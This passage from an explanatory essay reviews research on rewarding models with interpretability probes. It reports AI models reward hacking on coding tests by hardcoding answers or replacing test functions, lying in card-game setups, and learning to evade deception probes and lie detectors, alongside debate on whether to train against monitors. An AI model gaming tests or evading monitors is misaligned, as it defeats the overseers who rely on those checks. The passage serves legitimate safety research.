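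Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance with the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where π₀ is the original model, and multiply it by a strength β. The behaviour with the best balance of reward and penalty is known exactly:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

In the example, with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.2, the model is honest 84% of the time and cheats undetected 12% of the time. With β = 0.05, it cheats undetected 98% of the time. The stronger penalty keeps the model mostly honest here because the original model rarely wrote the texts that fool the probe.

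Raising λ helps only if the probe still reads above 0 on those texts. If it reads 0.3, their reward is 0.7 at λ = 1 but only 0.4 at λ = 2, which is less than the reward for honesty. Taufeeque and colleagues found that raising either penalty made honest models substantially more likely. When both penalties were high enough, all four models they studied passed their coding tests as often as models that had no incentive to cheat. Retraining the probes during training made little difference.

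Models came to evade some detectors in studies where they could earn a high reward only through the behaviour the detector looks for. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports that penalties on what a model writes can change its written reasoning even if they apply only to the final answer.

### Drift without a push

The same weights produce a model's text and its activations, so training that targets the text also changes the activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a model on programming tasks where it could see the test that would score it. A length penalty made hardcoding the expected answer more rewarding than solving the problem. Deception probes trained on other kinds of text had an AUC of about 0.99 before this training and between 0.38 and 0.66 afterwards.

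The drift occurred without a probe in the reward, and adding one did not make it larger. A new probe trained on examples of this particular cheating still detected it perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. But general deception probes failed even when trained after the reinforcement learning. A rotation cannot explain that failure, since a new probe would adapt to the rotation. The model seems to have stopped representing this cheating as a kind of deception. The share of its responses that called the cheating acceptable also rose, from 10–40% to 45–65%.

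*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compares old and refitted probes after 14 runs of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answer. In the seven runs that ended with an honesty score of zero, the old probes were right only 51–69% of the time, while the refitted ones were right about 98% of the time. In the six runs that ended with an honesty score of 35 or more, the old probes were still right 87–95% of the time.

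Even in the seven worst runs, the old probes had an AUC of at least 0.92, so they still ranked most examples correctly. The problem was mostly the cut-off. Suppose a probe used to give positive examples 0.9 and negative ones 0.1, with a cut-off at 0.5, and drift lowers these readings to 0.4 and 0.05. The probe still ranks the examples perfectly, but it now flags nothing, so it is right only half the time if half the examples are positive. A developer could fix this by lowering the cut-off, and would be wrong to conclude that the information had gone.

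Drift could still become a problem when the probe is part of the reward. If ordinary training happens to lower the probe's reading for one style of cheating, that style earns more reward. The policy gradient did not cause the drift, but it then makes that style more common. Taufeeque and colleagues saw no sign that a probe penalty increased drift, but honest solutions were fairly easy to find in their tasks. The essay's author thinks the result might differ where honest solutions are much rarer.

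### Rewarding a model for taking back false claims

One way to keep drift out of the reward is to run the probe on a model that never changes. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models make up. They work at Goodfire and trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model, to reconsider its own claims. Their method has four stages:

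1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be false.
2. If the second probe puts that chance at 70% or more, the model considers the claim again in a separate context. It can keep the claim, correct it, or retract it.
3. Another probe grades the result. There is one for corrections and one for retractions.
4. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high grades more common.

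To train the probes, the team had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check about 5 million claims with web searches. It found 23% of them unsupported. The probe that recognises false claims reached an AUC of 0.94, and the other three about 0.88.

The reward depends on both the probes and the original Gemma, which is used to check that each response is readable and specific. An unreadable response earns −0.2 and a vague one earns nothing. Keeping the claim never earns anything, while a good retraction can earn up to 0.65 and a good correction up to 0.95, which favors supplying the right fact when the model can.

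During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes text the trained model has written. In Goodfire's blog post about the work, *Features as Rewards*, the researchers say this copy stops the gradient from flowing through the probes. But the policy gradient would not flow through them even without the copy. The copy protects against drift, because the same text gets the same reading whatever the activations of the model that wrote it. This fixes the reward for each text, so the term that policy-gradient methods leave out, the gradient of the reward with respect to the trained model's weights, is zero.

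The drawback of this protection is that the probes score text using the frozen copy's activations and no longer read those of the model in training. If the trained model internally represented a claim as false but worded it exactly as the original model words its true claims, the probes could not detect the difference.

Gemma's activations are still a better guide than its written grades. When the team used the probes to pick the best of 256 responses from the untrained model, the choice was successful 34% of the time, compared with 22% using Gemma's written grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's written grades made the model hallucinate more.

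### What the 58% includes

Most of the reported 58% reduction in hallucinations depends on probes that keep running after training. These probes flag claims as the model writes, and the model inserts its corrections into the answer.

| | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
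| The same, after crediting false claims it took back | 7.4 | 58% |

The largest drop, from 15.8 to 9.6, happens because the model makes fewer false claims in the rest of an answer once it has corrected itself. Even without the new training, hallucinations fell by 31% when the model used the same probes and inserted its own corrections. The trained model reduced them by 57% under the same conditions, and by 58% when the best of 32 responses was chosen for each flagged claim. Reinforcement learning therefore accounts for about 26 percentage points of the total reduction.

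A model could also reduce false claims by saying less. With corrections inserted, answers contained 59 claims instead of 64, a 7% drop that explains only a small part of the improvement. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made as many claims as before. It scored within about a point of the original model on nine of ten standard benchmarks, but its score on the tenth, MMLU, fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

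Training also had a side effect. When the probes flagged a true claim by mistake, the model stood by it about 38% of the time before training and almost never afterward, as one would expect from a reward that gives no credit for keeping a claim. The trained model wrongly retracts about one true claim per answer, and the 58% figure already counts these errors against the method. In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. In one, the model began to explain a real Supreme Court case, then said it had never heard of the case and kept retracting what it wrote.

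Gemini both labelled the data for the probes and judged the final result. If it tends to reject true but obscure claims, the probes will have learned to do the same, and the evaluation will count that as success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't eliminate it.

### What the probes saved

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini for the same steps would have cost at least $344,064 in web search fees alone. Goodfire's blog post gives a lower figure for the method, about $2,500 for all 360 steps.

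The 90-fold difference excludes the cost of training the probes. Gemini checked each of the 5 million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same prices, this would cost about $58,000 if each request involved one paid search. The method would still be more than five times cheaper for a single run, and later runs could reuse the probes.

### Did the probes still work afterwards?

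Prasad and colleagues also ran the probes on the trained model's own activations. The two probes that find false claims worked almost as well as they had on the original model, catching 61% of false claims instead of 62%, with 1.3 false alarms per answer instead of 1.2. However, the reward did not depend directly on these two probes, so training put less pressure on the model to evade them.

The two grading probes are the more important test, because training did optimise their scores. The team used them to choose one of 32 responses to each flagged claim, applying them to either the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's. The chosen response succeeded 55% of the time in both cases. But a single response with no selection succeeded 52% of the time, so a much worse probe might have come close to the same result. Comparing the grading probes' AUC on the two sets of activations would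 be a more sensitive test.

The team concludes that the intended behaviour was easier for the model to learn than evading the probes, and adds that more training could change this. Their results fit that explanation, since a model that is unsure of a fact can always earn a decent reward by saying so. To find out how much the frozen copy contributed, one would have to repeat the training with probes that read the model being trained.

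Goodfire later reproduced the method on Silico, its platform for training models, according to *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*. A reproduction by another group would be stronger evidence, especially if it used a different model to judge the answers.

### A penalty for cheating on tests

Solving a hard programming problem is more difficult than retracting a claim, so a model has more to gain by cheating. *Steering RL Training* trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function that tests its code. Using the loophole is a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. At first, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. After 200 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, it hacked 79% of the time.

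The researchers trained a probe on the original model's activations to recognise these hacks. They used it either as a penalty, removing the reward for passing the tests whenever the probe flagged a response, or as a screen, dropping flagged responses from training. They compared the probe with a perfect monitor, versions of that monitor that were deliberately wrong 10% or 30% of the time, and a language model acting as a judge. They did three training runs for each combination.

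With the probe as a penalty, none of the three models learned to hack. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but it did better than the monitor that was 90% accurate. With that monitor, one run in three led to hacking, and the final models hacked 15% of the time on average. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect an early sign of hacking.

A simpler reason may be that accuracy counts false alarms and missed hacks equally, but only missed hacks let the model earn reward by hacking. The language model judge was right only about half the time during training, yet it caught 85–95% of hacks, and using it as a penalty still gave some protection. Its many false alarms made the model worse at programming. The 90% monitor made its errors at random, so it always let about a tenth of the hacks through.

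How many missed hacks are too many depends on how hard the problem is. In this experiment, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.5, passing the tests earned another 3, and the penalty was also 3. If the monitor catches a share r of hacks and an honest attempt succeeds with probability q, then, leaving false alarms aside,

average reward for hacking = 0.5 + 3 × (1 − r)

average reward for honesty = 0.5 + 3 × q

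Honesty earns a higher average reward than hacking only if the model solves the problem more often than the monitor misses a hack. When the monitor catches 90% of hacks (r = 0.9), hacking earns 0.8 on average, which is more than honesty earns on any problem the model solves less than 10% of the time. Training compared answers to the same problem, so success on easy problems could not make up for this. The researchers found that the run with the 90% monitor failed in this way. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for hacking to −0.1, but it would also have made each false alarm more harmful.

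The experiment hardly tests whether the probe would hold up against a model that already hacks often. At the start, only about one step in four had a hack or an attempted one in its batch of 256 responses. If the probe catches these early examples, hacking never becomes common, and the model gets little practice at it. Each run with the probe penalty had at most 3 successful hacks in about 51,000 responses. The experiment does show that an imperfect probe can keep a rare behaviour from becoming common.

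Screening was less reliable. Even with a perfect monitor, hacking rose slightly, to 0.9%, because nothing discouraged the habit of writing replacement tests alongside correct solutions. With the probe as a screen, the model learned to hack in one run out of three. During that run, the probe became less accurate and began to remove more than half of the responses. The hacks it missed then made up a large share of the remaining responses, so they strongly influenced training.

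In the runs where models learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points from start to end. The researchers saw some signs that the models had learned to exploit weaknesses in the monitors, but they had too few runs to be sure. Accuracy could also fall this much just because the models hacked more often. For example, if a monitor correctly classifies 95% of honest responses and 75% of hacks throughout training, its accuracy falls from 93% to 77% as hacks grow from 10% to 90% of responses. Tracking the share of hacks caught separately from false alarms would help to distinguish these explanations.

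Here the researchers could recognise every hack from the code, so they did not strictly need a probe. A probe would be more useful for detecting cheating that is harder to check. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking at scale and in real time, but uses them to monitor models, so it doesn't test the effect of making them part of the reward.

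### Choosing between two answers

A detector can also influence training through preference learning, in which the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A probe or lie detector can help decide which answer is better. As with the policy gradient, no gradient flows through the detector, because its reading only determines the order of the two answers.

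Collecting all the pairs before training also prevents the model from earning a reward for a new kind of lie it discovers during training. But the data still contain the detector's mistakes. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a truthful answer and a more pleasing lie, and the lie is marked as preferred unless the detector catches it. A detector that catches 80% of lies produces 80 pairs that favour the truth and 20 that favour the lie. The model mostly learns to tell the truth if the missed lies look much like the others, but if they share a feature that sets them apart, it can learn to be truthful except in those cases.

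Cundy and Gleave found that preference learning with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector (*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, 2025).

This may also explain why fresh probes still worked on the preference-trained models in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. Preference training doesn't directly reward changes in activations, and a model may need to represent toxicity to avoid it.

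### High reward, no better at the task

A reward based on internal features can also fail when the model hides nothing, if the features don't measure what the developer wants. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026) reports such a case with Octo-Base, a model that controls simulated robots. Its sparse autoencoder features varied with the task and its phases, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers turned these features into a reward and used it to choose among possible sequences of movements, without further training.

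The chosen sequences scored much higher on this reward than random ones, but the robot succeeded in one of four episodes, the same as when the researchers chose sequences at random or used random features. Their sampling procedure succeeded in three of the four without this selection, and the model's normal procedure succeeded in all four.

Four episodes are too few to show that the reward made the robot worse. But the model cannot have learned to evade anything, since its weights never changed. The features were associated with success in the movements the model normally makes, and that association may not hold for movements selected because they score unusually high. Prasad and colleagues had a safeguard against this because they trained their probes on hundreds of thousands of graded corrections and retractions, the same kind of text the reward would later score.

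## How can one tell a clearer model from a better-looking measurement?

The robot experiment was easy to judge because anyone can count how often a robot succeeds, but deception is harder to count. Suppose a developer has a probe that detects 90% of a chatbot's lies. After the developer trains the chatbot further with a sparsity penalty, the probe almost never flags anything. The chatbot may have stopped lying, or it may lie as often as before but represent its lies in a form the probe can't detect.

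If a probe stops flagging lies after training with the penalty, the developer should first train a second copy of the model for equally long without it. If the probe stops flagging lies in both copies, ordinary drift is the more likely explanation. The developer should also check whether the probe still scores lies higher than true statements. If it does, it only needs a new cut-off.

### Does the model still lie?

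The developer should test behaviour first, because the result determines how to interpret a probe that detects no deception. This requires situations in which the model is clearly lying, and a false statement is not enough, since the model could be mistaken. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. One proposal in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* is to use games such as Liar's Poker, where the truth is known. The group was less keen on transcripts of models simply told to deceive, which it considered too easy or too unrealistic.

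In our example, the model draws a card that its opponent can't see and says what it is, while a program records the actual card. If the model lied in 30% of games before the sparsity training and still lies that often afterward, the probe has failed. This fits the definition of obfuscation, even though nothing in the training rewarded the model for evading the probe.

If the model tells no lies in 300 games, the probe may be right. But a model that lies in 1% of games has about a 5% chance of telling no lies in 300, so the test can't rule out rare lying. It is also weak evidence about lies outside card games. Tests of the model's internals are most valuable for behaviour that such games would miss, although researchers can only check those tests in cases where they already know the answer.

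Suppose the sparse model still lies in 30% of games. The developer now wants to know how the probe lost track of the lies.

### What a fresh probe can show

The next step is to train a fresh linear probe on the sparse model's activations during the games. If it identifies the lies, those activations still contain information about lying, and the old probe failed because the representation changed. But the fresh probe may be detecting something else that correlates with lying.

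Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can learn labels unrelated to the property it is meant to detect. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's *selectivity* (unrelated to the selectivity of neurons) is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

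| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was hardly better than the linear one at the real task, but it was much better at memorising. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

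*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best way to solve the task is to memorise each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised its answers, not that it did so on the real task.

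Giving each word a random label wouldn't make sense as a control for lies, because lies depend on the whole situation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers a control that is easier to adapt. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To make control probes, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained on those. All 50 real probes beat their controls, with an average AUC gain of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

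In the card game, the card is the equivalent of position. Suppose the model is dealt high and low cards equally often, and lies in 50% of games with a low card and 10% of games with a high one. A probe that uses only the card can rank lies above true statements with an AUC of about 0.74. Shuffling the labels among games with the same card preserves this advantage, so a control probe should also reach about 0.74. If the fresh probe reaches 0.95, the other 0.21 must come from something besides the card.

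If the linear probe fails, the developer can try a nonlinear one, but its success is harder to interpret. The activations probably represent both the card the model holds and the card it has announced, so a nonlinear probe can detect a mismatch between them even if the model never represents the statement as a lie. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing probes with others trained on random representations. If the nonlinear probe does almost as well on a network with random weights, it is probably computing the mismatch itself.

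### Looking in other places

The signal may also have moved to another layer, so the developer should train probes throughout the network. Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare layers. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may make individual words easier to recognise.

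A newly trained linear probe works even after a rotation, so it can't show whether a rotation is why the old probe failed. To find out, the developer can fit a rotation between the two models' activations on ordinary text, as McCann did between two checkpoints, and use it to align the activations before running the old probe again. If the old probe now works, the whole layer has rotated and there is no sign that lying was affected in particular. If it still fails while a new probe works, the representation of lying has changed in some other way. The fitted rotation has to be tested on new text because it could easily overfit: it has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters when each activation is 4,096 numbers.

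The developer may instead have found a neuron in the sparse model that seems to represent lying. The SoLU ratings showed that a neuron's strongest activations are not enough to judge it by. Suppose 95 of this neuron's 100 strongest activations occur on lies, as do 400 of its 10,000 weak ones. The strongest activations would suggest that it responds almost only to lies, but more than four-fifths of the lies that activate it do so only weakly. Sampling from every part of the activation range, both before and after normalisation, would reveal this, but it would not show whether the weak activations affect what the model says.

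### Does the model use the information?

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses the information that a probe can detect. They erased one kind of linguistic information from the final activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured how well the model still predicted words. To erase the information, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe used, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

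In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict and was right 94% of the time before anything was erased.

| Information erased | Probe accuracy before erasure (always guessing the commonest label) | Word prediction after erasure | After random erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Broad part of speech | 92% (32%) | 61.9% | 89.7% |
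| Grammatical role | 76% (11%) | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, yet erasing the boundary information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not predict how much erasing a property hurt performance.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, but only in earlier layers. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it mostly did in training, erasing the start or end of phrases lowered its accuracy by 0.8 or 1.5 points, slightly more than random erasure did.

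The result for grammatical role has a different problem, because the erasure destroyed too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and found that accuracy fell to 8.7% after erasing grammatical role, but to 4.7% after random erasure. The method had applied 779 projections to activations that contain only 768 numbers, so it isn't surprising that little survived. LEACE needed 41 projections and left accuracy at 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after 41 random projections. BERT therefore seems to use grammatical role at this point, but erasing it lowers accuracy by about 7 percentage points rather than 85. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, partly because the data were unavailable.

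The developer could use LEACE to erase the information about lying while the sparse model plays. If the model then lies in 5% of games, and random erasure leaves the rate near 30%, the model probably uses that information or something closely tied to it, such as the value of the card. Elazar and colleagues check whether the erasure also removed other information by giving the true labels back to the model and retraining the steps after the erasure. If performance doesn't recover, the erasure removed more than the intended property.

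If the model still lies in 30% of games after the erasure, the result is ambiguous. Barez and colleagues point out that another copy of the information or the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves could preserve the behaviour.

### Ablating circuits and their copies

Suppose the developer finds a circuit that seems to produce the lies. The natural test is to ablate the circuit, then restore it and ablate everything else. Barez and colleagues define two scores for this, where performance is any measure of the behaviour:

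necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit ablated) / (performance of the whole model)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else ablated) / (performance of the whole model)

Here, performance could be the false card's logit minus the true card's when the model lies. If this difference is 2.0 in the whole model, 1.7 without the circuit and 1.8 with the circuit alone, sufficiency is 0.9 but necessity is 0.15. The circuit can produce the lie, but removing it has little effect, so there may be a copy or a backup elsewhere in the model. If necessity were high and sufficiency low, the circuit would be only part of the mechanism.

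To test a suspected copy, the developer has to ablate it alone and then together with the circuit. If the difference falls by 0.3 without the circuit, by 0.2 without the suspected copy, and by 1.8 without both, each can largely compensate for the loss of the other. Finding a possible copy to test is harder, because a network with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Nobody can try every combination in a large model, so a negative result covers only the combinations tested.

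Ablating almost any important component can stop a model from lying, because it may stop the model from speaking sensibly. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend ablating random components of the same total size for comparison, and checking the effect on other behaviours. In the card game, the model should still be able to announce its card truthfully after the ablation.

High sufficiency can mislead too. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found circuits that could do a task alone, but used a shortcut that did not explain how the whole model did it. Ablating components by fixing them at their averages is also a fairly lenient test. A stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with one from a randomly chosen input. It also swaps activations that the explanation treats as equivalent, such as two different strengths that both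 supposedly mean "this is a lie". In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the random replacement alone much harder to pass than averaging. They think averaging is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is, but the shortcut circuits also came from fixing nodes at their averages, which makes this less reassuring.

Researchers can also swap activations between pairs of prompts, but this misses whatever the two prompts share. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so swapping could not reveal the part of the circuit that copies the name. Similarly, if the opponent is the same in both versions of a card game, swapping won't reveal components that track whether the opponent is easy to fool.

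### Explanations that stop working on new data

All these tests could work on the card game and still give the developer a poor idea of how the model lies elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues show how this can happen in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers to close brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unclosed bracket, and compared the simplified model with the original.

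One simplification kept only the four strongest directions in the queries and keys, which determine where the layer attends. On familiar bracket patterns, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from the original's. The strongest directions seemed to capture coarse features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and to miss finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar patterns.

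A different simplification erred the other way. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend only to its top-scoring bracket, instead of spreading some attention over others. The simplified model matched the original in every test except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original handled deep nesting.

They found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict Java code one character at a time. When a model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention head preserved 75% of its correct predictions in Java but as few as 61% in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code showed no clear gap, so new data doesn't always expose a bad simplification. These models were still small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

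An interpretability penalty changes the model itself, so there isn't a more complicated original running behind it. But people still understand the trained model through simplifications, such as a small circuit or a short description of a neuron. The developer should therefore use the explanation of lying in card games to predict how the model will behave in another setting, such as a negotiation, and write the predictions down before running it. If the predictions are wrong, the circuit may be real but specific to cards. Correct predictions would be much better evidence than a higher score on more card games, though they still wouldn't cover every situation in which the model might lie.

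### Have researchers tested whether penalties affect deception?

No published study seems to have measured deceptive behaviour in a model trained under a penalty for sparsity, modularity or locality. Gao and colleagues mention deception only as something that could later be studied with a sparse model trained alongside a dense one. Their existing models, which write Python, are not suited to a deception game.

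The closest evidence comes from ordinary pruning, which deletes weights so that a model needs less compute to run. Fu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Weights but Not Truth*, deleted half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retraining it. They kept the weights with the highest product of size and typical input strength. They then trained new linear probes to distinguish true from false statements about subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical elements. The probes were less accurate on the pruned model than on the original for every set of statements.

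The researchers also measured how far apart true and false statements were in each layer, relative to the variation within each group. This separation changed little when they deleted between 20% and 50% of the weights, but dropped sharply at 65%. The best layers were always around 10 to 15, so the signal did not seem to have moved to a different depth here.

Fu and colleagues tried to protect the signal by keeping more weights in the layers with the best separation and deleting more elsewhere, but the probes got worse. This may be because the middle layers depend on the output of earlier ones. Keeping more of the weights in the early layers helped, and the improved method reached about 88% accuracy with half the weights deleted.

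This suggests that the developer's probe may be quiet because the model has lost connections and represents truth less clearly, even if it lies no less and is under no pressure to hide. But the comparison is loose, because a model trained with a penalty can adapt as it loses connections. Fu and colleagues also tested whether probes could recognise false statements and how well the model answered factual questions, not whether it deceived anyone to achieve a goal.

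A direct test looks feasible. Draye and colleagues have already removed nearly all the attention connections from OLMo-7B, which should be large enough to play simple bluffing games if it is also trained to follow instructions. Researchers could train one copy to be sparse in the same way, give another the same amount of ordinary training, compare how often the two lie, and train new probes on both.

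## Should interpretability tools be used in training at all?

To find out whether a sparse copy of OLMo-7B still lies, researchers would need probes that it hadn't been trained against. But if developers keep a tool only for inspection, they can use it to detect a bad model but not to improve it. Researchers disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether inspection or training is the more important use.

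### The case for training on outputs alone

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes a 2025 passage in which he calls training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". He would train only on a model's outputs, never on the method that produces them or on anything a tool finds when developers study that method. Developers rely on the tool to learn when a model misbehaves, and training on it teaches the model to defeat it. They could then no longer use the tool to check whether training had gone wrong, as they can when they train only on outputs.

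Nanda thinks this rule singles out internals unfairly. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he points out that all training optimises some stand-in for what developers want. Internals might also reveal what outputs can't, such as whether a model behaved well for the right reasons or only because it recognised a test. williawa bases an argument on this in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026). If reward depends only on outputs, a model that behaves well just to get through training earns as much reward as one that is honest throughout.

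One can accept Nanda's comparison and draw the opposite conclusion. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), John Wentworth objects even to training against detectors of bad *outputs*, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. So Mowshowitz needs another reason to treat training on the output differently from training on the method. Bronson Schoen offers one in a comment on Nanda's post. After training on behaviour, a developer can still check the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and then its activations, but after training on the activations, there is no earlier stage left to check.

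Nanda replies that researchers can look at activations in more than one way. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. He also doubts that there is much to lose yet. In February 2026 he trusted no existing lie detector and thought companies' use of interpretability in safety reports was experimental. He may be right that there is little to lose, but if a lie detector is too unreliable for testing a model, it is also a poor guide for training one.

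Nanda defends research on these techniques. He doesn't know whether they would do more good than harm in frontier models, the most capable ones, and he wants experiments to find out. Schoen fears that companies would adopt anything that seemed to stop reward hacking and assume it caused no obfuscation until shown otherwise. Nanda answers that outsiders could easily test whether it did. They could run that test on an open model, but they couldn't inspect the model a company had actually trained.

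### What a held-out tool is worth

Matt MacDermott argues for keeping tools out of training in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). He imagines that Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker, and that both test people by asking them to translate one sentence. Alice stops passers-by in the street, while Bob puts up a poster announcing the question and the prize. Only Alice's winner is likely to speak French, because people who speak no French see Bob's poster and look up the answer.

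Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of every 1,000 models a company might train are bad. A tool flags 90% of the bad models and 5% of the good ones. If the company keeps the tool out of training and discards every model it flags, 20 bad models and 760 good ones pass, so 2.6% of the models that pass are bad.

Now suppose the company trains on the tool, and this halves the number of bad models to 100 but leaves the tool catching only 30% of them. Then 70 bad models and 855 good ones pass, so 7.6% of the models that pass are bad. That is a larger share than when the company didn't train on the tool, even though it now makes fewer bad models.

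*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, gives the general rule, which is Bayes' theorem. In terms of bad models, it is

odds of bad after passing = odds of bad before × (share of bad models that pass / share of good models that pass)

If the tool is held out of training, passing its test reduces the odds that a model is bad from 200:800, or 0.25, to 0.25 × 0.10/0.95 = 0.026. If the tool is used in training, the odds start lower, at 0.111, but passing the test reduces them only to 0.111 × 0.70/0.95 = 0.082. To do better than holding the tool out, training with it would have to cut the share of bad models from 20% to below about 3.4%, or below 2.6% if the tool then flagged nothing.

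The reply is that a large enough improvement is possible. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool a test that it could easily fool later, and the values it learns then may last. MacDermott assumes in the example that training on the tool doesn't make good models more common. Nobody knows these percentages for a real system, so the arithmetic shows only how large the improvement would have to be.

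Keeping the tool out of training also helps only if the company discards the models that fail the test, which is 22% of all models in the example. If each training run costs billions of dollars and the company will release the model even if it fails, training on the tool is the better choice, because 10% of models would be bad instead of 20%.

A company can also lose the benefit of a tool without adding its readings to the loss, if it responds to a failure by repeating the same training recipe until a model passes. Suppose a fifth of its recipes always produce bad models and the rest always produce good ones. If the company abandons a recipe as soon as one of its models fails, 2.6% of the models that pass are bad, as before. If it repeats each recipe until a model passes, a bad recipe takes about ten attempts on average, and 20% of the released models are bad, the same as with no test.

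*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* proposes a compromise in which a company may train on interpretability tools if it evaluates the version from before that training, trusts the new version no more than the old one, and makes both equally available. In the example, this preserves the 2.6%. The extra training might not lower that figure much, because the 20 bad models that passed are the ones the tool can't detect. Testing the old version also can't reveal anything the model learned during the extra training.

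### Adding a second tool

Suppose the company has a second tool, B, which also catches 90% of bad models and flags 5% of good ones. B's mistakes are unrelated to those of the first tool, A, and training on A doesn't affect B.

| Strategy | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Share of passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with A | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| Train on A, test with A | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |
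| Train on A, test with B | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Test with both A and B | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |

Adding a second tool reverses the earlier result, because training on tool A and testing with tool B is safer than only testing with A. But a company with both tools could reserve both for testing, which is even safer.

Training on A makes more sense if A is a weak test. If A caught only 40% of bad models, testing with both tools would leave 1.6% bad models among those that pass. Training on A and testing with B would still leave 1.2% if training halved the number of bad models as before, but training on a weak tool may not do that. So a company that trains on any of its tools should probably train on the weaker ones and test with the best.

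The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's position fits this arithmetic. He sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals or written reasoning, provided that developers reserve some way of telling what a model is really thinking and don't train on it or anything remotely similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate.

The condition about similarity is essential. Suppose B still catches 90% of bad models in an ordinary batch, but only half of those that A misses. After training on A, 70 of the 100 bad models pass A. B misses 35 of these and about 2 of the other 30, so about 4.1% of the models that pass B are bad. This is worse than testing with A alone without training on it.

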